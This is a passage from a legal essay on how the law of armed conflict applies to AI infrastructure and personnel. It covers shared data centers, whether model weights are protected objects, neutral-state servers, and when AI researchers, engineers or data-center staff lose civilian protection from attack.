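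The choice of test matters a great deal to civilians. Suppose State A can stop the army's software only by shutting down, for a month, a cloud network that also runs State B's payment system. On the ICRC's view, this is an attack and State A must consider proportionality. On Israel's view, it is an attack only if State A can expect it to cause physical harm, for instance to people who can't buy medicine. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, warns that overly narrow readings limit the protection the law gives civilians. The objection is strong because most cyber operations in war disable systems without physically damaging them.

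Some rules apply even to operations that are not attacks. State A must take constant care to spare civilians, and Israel accepts that a belligerent cannot blatantly disregard harm to them. Article 48 of the Protocol also requires states to direct their military "operations" only against military objectives, so State A could not shut down a purely civilian bank. States that have not joined the Protocol, such as Israel and the United States, are bound by this wording only if it is customary law, and not every lawyer accepts that it is.

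### Whether data is an object

Malware can also delete data without damaging any equipment. The deleted data counts as a damaged object only if data is an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". On this view, deleting data matters only if it causes physical effects or makes a system lose functionality.

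In *Military Objectives 2.0*, Mačák (2015) argues that data is an object because people can alter and destroy it. If data is not an object, a belligerent could delete valuable civilian records without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects. The Tallinn majority regarded this broader reading of "object" as a proposal for new law, but Mačák replies that applying an existing word to modern conditions doesn't require new law. Mačák also objects that the experts appealed to the word's ordinary meaning without explaining it, and that they neglected the treaty's context and purpose, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider.

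The broader reading may protect too much. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* discusses a rebel group that replaces the contents of a state news agency's website with propaganda. If all data is an object, the replacement looks like an attack on civilian property, although states have long used propaganda in war. Supporters can answer that customary law contains an exception for propaganda that breaks no other rule.

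Few states have taken a position on whether data is an object. Biggio and Kastelic count eleven, of which seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two think the question needs more study. Germany, France, Finland, Norway and Romania are among those that accept the view. Israel and Denmark reject it, and CCDCOE lists Chile as rejecting it too. The ICRC argues that excluding essential civilian data would leave a large gap in protection, though it has not tried to settle the status of all data. The critics seem right about the purpose of the law, but too few states have taken a position to settle what customary law requires.

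The dispute also affects criminal trials. According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024), Russian perpetrators have used more than 15 types of wiper malware, which destroys data and systems, during the war in Ukraine. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects but does not define "object". A defendant who had only erased data could therefore argue that they had not attacked an object.

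### Deleting model weights

Model weights are data, so State A could delete them and leave every chip working. Suppose it deletes the weights of State B's targeting model. On the Tallinn majority's view, the file is not an object, so it doesn't need to be a military objective. On the critics' view, the file is a military objective because of its use, provided that deleting it offers a definite military advantage. State A may delete it on either view, but the critics' condition is harder to meet if the army has other copies. Deleting one copy achieves little if the army can reload the weights in ten minutes. State A would have a better case if it could delete all the army's copies at once.

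The result is different for a commercial model that the army does not use. Suppose the company spent $400 million on training it and has only one copy. The Tallinn majority would probably not consider destroying the weights an attack, because the company can train a replacement on the same chips without repairing anything. The critics would treat the weights as a civilian object that State A may not attack, however little they cost to train, since the ban on attacking civilian objects does not depend on their value.

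Some supporters of protecting data would protect only certain kinds. The ICRC's examples of essential civilian data include medical records, tax records, bank accounts and companies' client files. A chatbot's weights do not obviously belong on this list, but the case is much stronger for the weights of a model that hospitals use to set drug doses. Those weights may be protected even if data does not legally count as an object, because Zhou notes that existing rules protecting certain activities, such as medical care, extend to the data those activities rely on.

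Heather Harrison Dinniss, another critic of the Tallinn majority, limits the argument to program code, while Mačák also includes the content that programs process. Weights are hard to classify because they are stored numbers, like content, but determine what the model does, like code. They should therefore qualify as objects under Mačák's approach and arguably under Dinniss's.

State B's army may also use the same general model as the public. If the army has its own copy, State A can delete that copy and leave the public one alone. If soldiers and hospitals use the same running copy, State A cannot delete it without also taking it from the hospitals. Critics of the Tallinn majority would then treat the file as a single military objective, and State A would have to include any patient deaths it expected from the deletion in its proportionality assessment. It is again unsettled whether State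 A must include the hospitals' loss of the model if nobody is physically harmed.

Altering weights can be more dangerous than deleting them. State A might alter State B's targeting model so that it no longer recognizes State A's tanks. If the change also makes the model mistake buses for tanks, State A can expect State B to fire on buses. The operation would then be an attack even under Israel's narrow test, and State A would have to count the passengers' expected deaths in its proportionality assessment.

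### The defender's duties

State B has duties to its own civilians. Under Article 58 of the Protocol, it must, as far as feasible, try to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Customary law contains a similar general duty. Just Security describes three ways to carry it out for data centers:

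- The army can avoid data centers that serve civilians. South Korea built a separate military center, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services.
- If the army needs a private provider, it can keep its data in physically separate facilities. Amazon makes self-contained modular data centers for the Pentagon.
- If the army has to share a facility, it can choose one that does not hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

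Separating the army's work with software alone would not satisfy the second option. It might keep the hospitals from reading the army's files, but a bomb would destroy both sets of files. The provider's automatic backup system can also undo physical separation by moving the army's work into a civilian hall when the military one fails. State B would need a contract that rules this out, which might leave its army with fewer backups.

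How far military and civilian computing can feasibly be separated depends on the work. Israel argues that large technology companies give it computing power that state-owned centers could not provide. This is a plausible reason for sharing a scarce AI cluster, but a poor one for storing ordinary intelligence files beside hospital records, since storage is much easier for an army to buy than AI computing power. UNIDIR considers it unsettled whether the law requires strict physical separation, and wants governments and companies to clarify who is responsible for which precautions.

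Article 58 is addressed to the parties to a conflict, but large data centers take years to plan and build. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to build data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war. The ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) similarly recommends planning military objectives with civilian protection in mind. Zhou wants states to use peacetime to separate military from civilian components and to clarify when military use turns civilian infrastructure into a military objective. If an army waits until war starts, separation may no longer be feasible because every suitable building is full.

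Even if State B ignores these duties, State A must follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Otherwise, the hospitals' patients would lose protection because their own government had put the army's servers beside their records.

### A data center in a third country

An army may also rely on a data center in a country that is not at war. Israel, for example, reportedly stored phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) notes reports that some of the data was in Ireland and that it informed decisions about targets. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed civilians, but announced on 25 September 2025 that it had disabled some of the services it provided to the Israeli military.

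Suppose Iran, while at war with Israel, had learned that the Dutch servers were also helping Israel choose targets in Iran. The servers would have met the definition of a military objective, which doesn't depend on the country they are in. But Iran would still have needed a justification under the UN Charter to bomb them, because a missile strike on the Netherlands would have been a use of force against a state that was not fighting Iran. The law of neutrality, which governs relations between belligerents and states outside the war, also makes neutral territory inviolable.

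That law restricts the neutral state too. Under the Tallinn Manual, a neutral state may not knowingly let a belligerent conduct hostilities from computers on its territory. If the neutral state fails to stop those hostilities, the other belligerent may take necessary steps, including cyber operations. Launching malware from Dutch servers would clearly be covered, but storing intelligence there is a harder case. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land war does not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using telephone and telegraph lines, even private ones, if it treats both sides equally. A cloud provider could compare itself to a telephone company, but the comparison is weak if its servers analyze the stored calls and help select targets, because a telephone line only carries messages.

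Even if the Netherlands had breached its duties as a neutral, Iran would not necessarily have a right to use missiles. Some states accept self-defence on the territory of a country unwilling or unable to stop attacks from there, but they have mostly invoked this against armed groups. UNIDIR warns that attacks on cloud facilities in neutral states could spread a war to new countries, and a strike on the Netherlands would start an armed conflict between it and Iran. Iran could instead ask the Dutch government to stop the military use. Microsoft's decision suggests this could work, so Iran would struggle to show that a missile was necessary if it had not asked first.

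## Whether AI researchers may be targeted

State A could also try to stop State B's AI project by killing the people who work on it. In peacetime this is plainly unlawful. Human rights law forbids a state to take life arbitrarily, and outside armed conflict its agents may generally kill only when nothing else will protect someone from death or serious injury. A researcher training a model poses no such threat. State A would also violate State B's sovereignty by sending agents there to kill, and a drone or missile attack would be a use of force.

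The United States and Israel dispute that human rights treaties bind them when they act abroad. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights applied the European Convention on Human Rights to acts abroad when it held Russia responsible for the fatal poisoning in London of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer. State B's complaint about its sovereignty doesn't depend on whether human rights treaties apply abroad.

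Self-defence could justify an operation on State B's territory, but training a model is not an armed attack, so State A would need evidence of something more. Even a valid claim would not make everyone useful to State B a lawful target, because the law of armed conflict would then determine whom State A may kill.

On 27 November 2020, a robotic machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, near Tehran. *Is Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (Pomerantz, 2020) reports that the European Union condemned the killing as a "criminal act". That description fits if Israel, which carried out the attack, was at peace with Iran. But Israel now says the two countries have been in an armed conflict for years. If that conflict had begun by 2020, the more permissive rules of war governed the killing. A government that wants to kill foreign scientists therefore has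 a legal reason to claim it is already at war.

### Taking a direct part in hostilities

In an armed conflict, the employees of an AI company are civilians unless they belong to the armed forces. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". While they take part, the enemy may attack them deliberately and need not count them as civilians when it assesses proportionality. Most lawyers regard this rule as customary law. The United States agrees that civilians who take a direct part lose their protection, but the *Department of Defense Law of War Manual* (2015) stresses that the United States has not adopted the Protocol's version of the rule.

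No treaty defines a "direct part". The ICRC held five meetings with legal experts between 2003 and 2008 to clarify the phrase, and then published its own reading, Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance is not binding, but most lawyers start from its three conditions. An act must meet all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
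- Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm in "one causal step", or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that will.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

Researchers usually fall outside the definition because of the second condition. The ICRC treats scientific research and the design and production of weapons as indirect participation, because they build up an army's capacity to do harm without causing the harm themselves. This is true even if the army could not fight without their work. Civilians who supply an army with food also keep their protection, although it can't fight without food. By contrast, one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without that lookout. A civilian who flies an armed drone from another continent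 also takes a direct part, because distance doesn't matter.

#### Objections from military lawyers

The meetings were contentious. According to Schmitt, who attended them, so many experts asked the ICRC to remove their names from the draft that it published the guidance without naming any participants. Schmitt was one of them. He accepts the three conditions in general but thinks the ICRC's interpretation of them repeatedly favors humanitarian concerns over military necessity, and that states will therefore be reluctant to follow it.

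Schmitt objects mainly to the phrase "one causal step". A civilian who reports troop movements may send the report to an intelligence center, which analyzes it and passes it to planners, who wait a day before ordering an attack. That takes several steps, yet the civilian surely takes a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt suspects the phrase may just be poor drafting, since the ICRC's examples of indirect participation are all much further from the fighting.

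The experts also argued about people who assemble improvised bombs. The ICRC compared them to workers in a munitions factory, whom all the experts considered protected. Those with military experience rejected the comparison, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan often built such bombs close to where they would soon use them. Schmitt also objects that the first condition covers acts that harm the enemy but not acts that strengthen one's own side, although a commander may worry just as much about an opponent growing stronger.

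The United States doesn't use the ICRC's test. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts that test with the American approach, which considers all the circumstances of the case. The American approach gives commanders more flexibility, but makes it harder for engineers to know in advance which work would make them lose their protection.

### Six people in State B

Suppose State A and State B are at war, and State A is considering whether it may kill six people who work on AI in State B.

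The first is a researcher who trains a general model for the public. She keeps her protection even if State B's army later adopts the model. Her work does not directly harm State A, and harming State A is not its purpose, so it fails the second and third conditions. Schmitt's more permissive approach gives the same result, because he does not think research becomes direct participation merely because it is useful to a weapons program.

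The second researcher is building a system that will pick out State A's vehicles in drone video. His work has a military purpose, but he is designing a weapon, which is indirect participation under the ICRC guidance. State A may be able to bomb the data center where he trains the system, but it may not shoot him on his way home. Some military lawyers would disagree if his contribution were critical enough. Their argument would be stronger if he were finishing the software for an attack the next morning, because he would resemble the bomb maker more than the factory worker.

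#### The engineer and the operator

The third person is an engineer who adapts the system while the army is using it. The day before an offensive, State A's troops cover their tanks with a new kind of netting, and the model stops recognizing the tanks. If the engineer retrains it overnight so that the army can find them in the morning, she probably takes a direct part in hostilities, because her work is an integral part of a particular operation. Installing a routine security update probably wouldn't count as direct participation.

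Cases like hers may become common. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that suppliers will need to constantly monitor and refine many military AI products during use, especially when an army lacks the expertise to manage them alone. Hickey and colleagues warn companies that an aggressive adversary may accuse their employees of direct participation in hostilities for refining models that identify military targets.

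Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon discusses such employees in *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Her example is Palantir, whose Maven system analyzes data for the US military and has reportedly identified possible targets in Iran. She argues that an engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities without knowing when or where the next strike will happen. In her view, engineers who maintain Palantir's general AI infrastructure keep their protection, as do its human resources staff. The distinction is sensible, but treating a whole campaign as one operation reads the ICRC's words too broadly, because they refer to a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". A campaign may last for months, and almost anyone who keeps the software running contributes to it.

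The fourth person, a civilian employee, uses the system to choose targets and sends them to artillery units. He takes a direct part in hostilities, because the ICRC guidance specifically includes identifying targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces. This would be true even if an officer had to approve each target. Palantir says that Maven makes no lethal decisions and that people choose the targets, which may answer a concern about machines that kill on their own but doesn't protect an employee who helps those people choose.

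Lawyers disagree about when State A may attack the operator. Under the ICRC guidance, civilians lose protection only while they prepare for a specific hostile act, travel to it, carry it out and return, so he would regain it at home each evening. The American manual rejects such "revolving door" protection for civilians who take part repeatedly. But if State B has authorized him to select targets as his regular job, State A could attack him at any time under the ICRC guidance too, because it would treat him as having in substance joined State B's armed forces, even without a uniform.

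#### The uniformed scientist and the reserve officer

The fifth person is a scientist in uniform who improves the army's weather forecasts. State A may attack her at any time, even while she is asleep. The American manual explains that membership in the armed forces is enough, partly because an army can give any member a combat role. The exceptions include medical and religious personnel, and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The forecaster is therefore easier to target lawfully than the civilian who is building a targeting system, although his work may be far more dangerous to State A. The benefit of this rule is that soldiers can apply it without judging the importance of each person's job.

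The sixth person is a company executive whom the army has commissioned as a reserve officer. In June 2025, for example, the US Army appointed four people from the technology industry as part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI.

The ICRC guidance says that members of the armed forces regain civilian protection when they leave active duty and return to civilian life, including as deactivated reservists. State A could therefore attack the executive while he is on duty at army headquarters, but not at a product launch a month later. It is harder to tell when he is off duty if he advises the army by video call from his company office and then joins a sales meeting. State A might argue that he never leaves duty, and that the army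 can recall him at short notice. The second argument is too broad, because it would also make teachers and bus drivers who serve in the reserve targets.

His commission doesn't change the status of his colleagues or the company's offices. An executive without a commission is usually a civilian too. Under the American manual, civilian leaders become targets if they have operational command or control of the armed forces, or if they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by authorizing a combat operation. Signing a contract to supply the army does not count as either.

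#### When State A is unsure who does what

State A may know that a company works for the army without knowing which employees choose targets and which maintain a hospital's software. If it is in doubt, the Protocol requires it to treat a person as a civilian, and the ICRC would also presume that a civilian is not taking a direct part in hostilities. The American manual long rejected a presumption of civilian status but now has one for people as well as objects, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains. A job title on a public profile would seldom be enough to overcome the presumption. *Will the centre hold?* (2023) argues that civilians' digital work amounts to direct participation only in narrow circumstances. An attacker who knows little more than where someone works should therefore expect that person to be protected.

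### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Before it killed Fakhrizadeh, Israel had killed several other Iranian nuclear scientists, some of them with magnetic bombs that attackers on motorcycles attached to their cars. On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program, and its military announced the same day that it had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and experts. Israel's ambassador to France later told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died in the war. Some died at home with members of their families. These relatives were civilians, so Israel had to weigh their expected deaths whether or not the scientists were lawful targets.

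In *Operation “Rising Lion”*, the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) gives two justifications for attacking the scientists. The first is that some of them were serving in Iran's armed forces, either in the regular military or in its emergency command. If they were, Israel could lawfully attack them whatever their work was, as long as the law of armed conflict applied. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* finds that it applied from the first Israeli strike at the latest, whether or not the war itself was legal.

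Other scientists worked for SPND, a research organization within Iran's defense ministry. Working for a ministry does not make someone a member of the armed forces, so Israel had to argue that they were taking a direct part in hostilities. Israel says that they all had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it to develop and assemble nuclear weapons for use against Israel, and so were working toward "a pivotal effect on the outcome of the armed conflict".

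This wording resembles a footnote in the ICRC guidance. According to the footnote, the experts generally considered civilian scientists protected, but some doubted whether this held in extreme cases where a civilian's expertise was of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value", as with nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War. The footnote gives Israel some support, but it records some experts' doubts and does not establish an exception.

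#### The arguments for and against

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Schmitt sets out the case for treating the scientists as targets. He reasons that merely possessing a nuclear weapon restricts what a state's enemy can do, because the enemy must avoid operations that might provoke the weapon's use, so developing one is likely to cause military harm. He also finds that scientists who knowingly work on a weapon meet the third condition. To assess causation, he would ask how critical a person's work is to using force against the enemy. He argues that a broad reading of direct participation protects civilians in general by encouraging them to stay away from the fighting.

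Schmitt cites the late Hays Parks, an American military lawyer who thought some people do work so critical to military success that they are "civilians in name and garb only". Parks suggested asking whether a government exempts a person from military service because they are worth more to the war in their civilian job. His prime example was scientists in key positions in a vital weapons program. Schmitt leans toward finding that Israel's attacks complied with the law of armed conflict, but says that he lacks the facts to be sure and that lawyers he respects will disagree.

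*Beyond the Reactor* presents the opposing view, that scientists take part in hostilities only indirectly under the ICRC guidance. Iran had no nuclear weapon in June 2025. Before the scientists' work could harm Israel, someone had to finish a bomb, fit it to a missile and decide to use it. Schmitt can shorten this chain by counting possession itself as harm, but every new weapon restricts an enemy to some degree, and the designers of tanks and fighter aircraft are still protected from attack. Keskin Kalyon adds a warning from Melzer, who wrote the ICRC guidance, that tests based on how critical a person is invite self-serving use. The attacker decides who is critical and has an incentive to include the people it most wants to kill.

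The argument against targeting the SPND scientists is stronger under present law. Israel's argument requires an exception for decisive expertise, and neither the Protocol nor the ICRC guidance contains one. The result would be less certain for a scientist who was arming a finished bomb for a planned attack, because that work would be part of a particular operation.

### How far the comparison with AI researchers holds

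A government that expects superintelligence to decide wars could describe a leading AI researcher in almost the same words that Israel used about the SPND scientists. Only a few people may know how to make the largest training runs succeed, and a rival may believe that their model will give State B a decisive advantage. But most AI researchers are much further from hostilities than Israel said the SPND scientists were. Israel accused them of building a particular weapon to use against it, whereas a researcher who improves a general model may be helping programmers, doctors and soldiers at once. Her work therefore does not meet the condition of belligerent nexus, however powerful the model becomes.

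Schmitt's argument about possession is also harder to apply to AI. States know roughly what a nuclear bomb can do, and its existence changes an enemy's plans at once. A new AI model may have military uses that nobody has tested, and an army may need months to build it into weapons. State A would be killing someone because of an advantage State B might obtain later. Schmitt would ask how advanced the program is, whether the weapon would change the fighting, whether State B could deliver it and how much the researcher contributes. For most commercial AI projects, State A could not answer these questions with any confidence.

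The comparison works best for a secret military project. Suppose State B's defense ministry employs a small team to build a model that will disable State A's air defenses, and only the team's chief scientist can make the model work. She has a hostile purpose and rare expertise, so Schmitt's approach might allow State A to attack her. The ICRC guidance would still protect her while she develops the model, but she would lose that protection if she prepared it for a planned attack on a particular night.

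The broader approach would also expose State A's own researchers to attack. A large company may employ hundreds of people whose work an enemy could call critical, and they live in ordinary neighborhoods.

### Staff inside a data center that is a lawful target

A data center's technicians do not become targets when the building becomes a military objective. The ICRC guidance gives the example of a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port. The enemy may attack the truck, but must count the driver's probable death when it assesses proportionality. The same rule applies to a technician who repairs cooling pumps in a hall that runs targeting software. State A may destroy the hall even if it expects her to die, provided the attack is proportionate.

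The US Department of Defense once took a different view. Just Security's *Defense Dept Law of War Manual and Its Unintended Readings* recounts the dispute over the 2015 edition of the department's manual, which said that workers in places such as munitions factories had assumed the risk and that harm to them would not make an attack disproportionate. Marty Lederman, a critic, said this threatened to undo the proportionality rule, because bridges and apartment buildings can also be military objectives. In December 2016 the department revised the manual to require commanders to consider such workers and take feasible precautions to protect them. Just Security's *How to Read the Department of Defense’s Revised Law of War Manual* describes the change as bringing the manual into line with those of American allies.

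The revision left room to argue that the workers count for less than other civilians. Shortly before it, the department's general counsel had said that commanders could consider the workers' choice to support military operations. A footnote in the revised manual also quotes a commentary that doubts whether their deaths weigh as heavily. Officials told reporters and scholars that the footnotes do not state the department's view of the law, but the manual does not explain this, so a military lawyer could easily be misled.

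Suppose 40 technicians work in the hall by day and five at night, and an attack would kill everyone there. State A's commander considers up to 20 civilian deaths proportionate to the military gain. If each technician counts as one civilian, a daytime attack is unlawful. If the commander counts each as a third of a civilian, the 40 deaths count as about 13 and the attack seems acceptable. Real commanders have no such exact limit, but a discount would have the same effect on their judgment. A night attack would be proportionate either way, and the duty to take precautions would require State A to wait for night if waiting would not lose the military advantage.

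The critics have the better argument. Janina Dill, a scholar of the laws of war, points out that under the law a person either counts as one civilian or is a lawful target. Oona Hathaway, Lederman and Schmitt found no state practice that supported a discount. Schmitt's agreement matters because he usually gives more weight to military necessity than the ICRC does. Dieter Fleck, a German expert on the law of armed conflict, considers the question open and thinks that soldiers' common sense might favor a discount, though he sees serious ethical difficulties. A discount would be especially hard to defend in a shared data center, where a technician may not know that the army is a customer and so may not have chosen to support it.

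State A can reduce the harm by warning the staff, but those who stay remain civilians. When Iran threatened American technology companies in March 2026, it told their employees to leave at once and residents within a kilometer to seek safety. That warning did not entitle Iran to ignore harm to anyone who kept working.

Employees might also stay in the hope that their presence will prevent an attack. The ICRC holds that such voluntary human shields usually keep their civilian protection when the attack comes from the air or artillery, because they don't physically stop the weapon. Many of the military experts at its meetings disagreed. Schmitt argues that a legal obstacle can protect a target better than a physical one, so people who deliberately create it take a direct part in hostilities and should not count in the proportionality assessment. Even on that view, State A would need evidence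 that the staff were there to shield the building, since most people in a data center are there to work.
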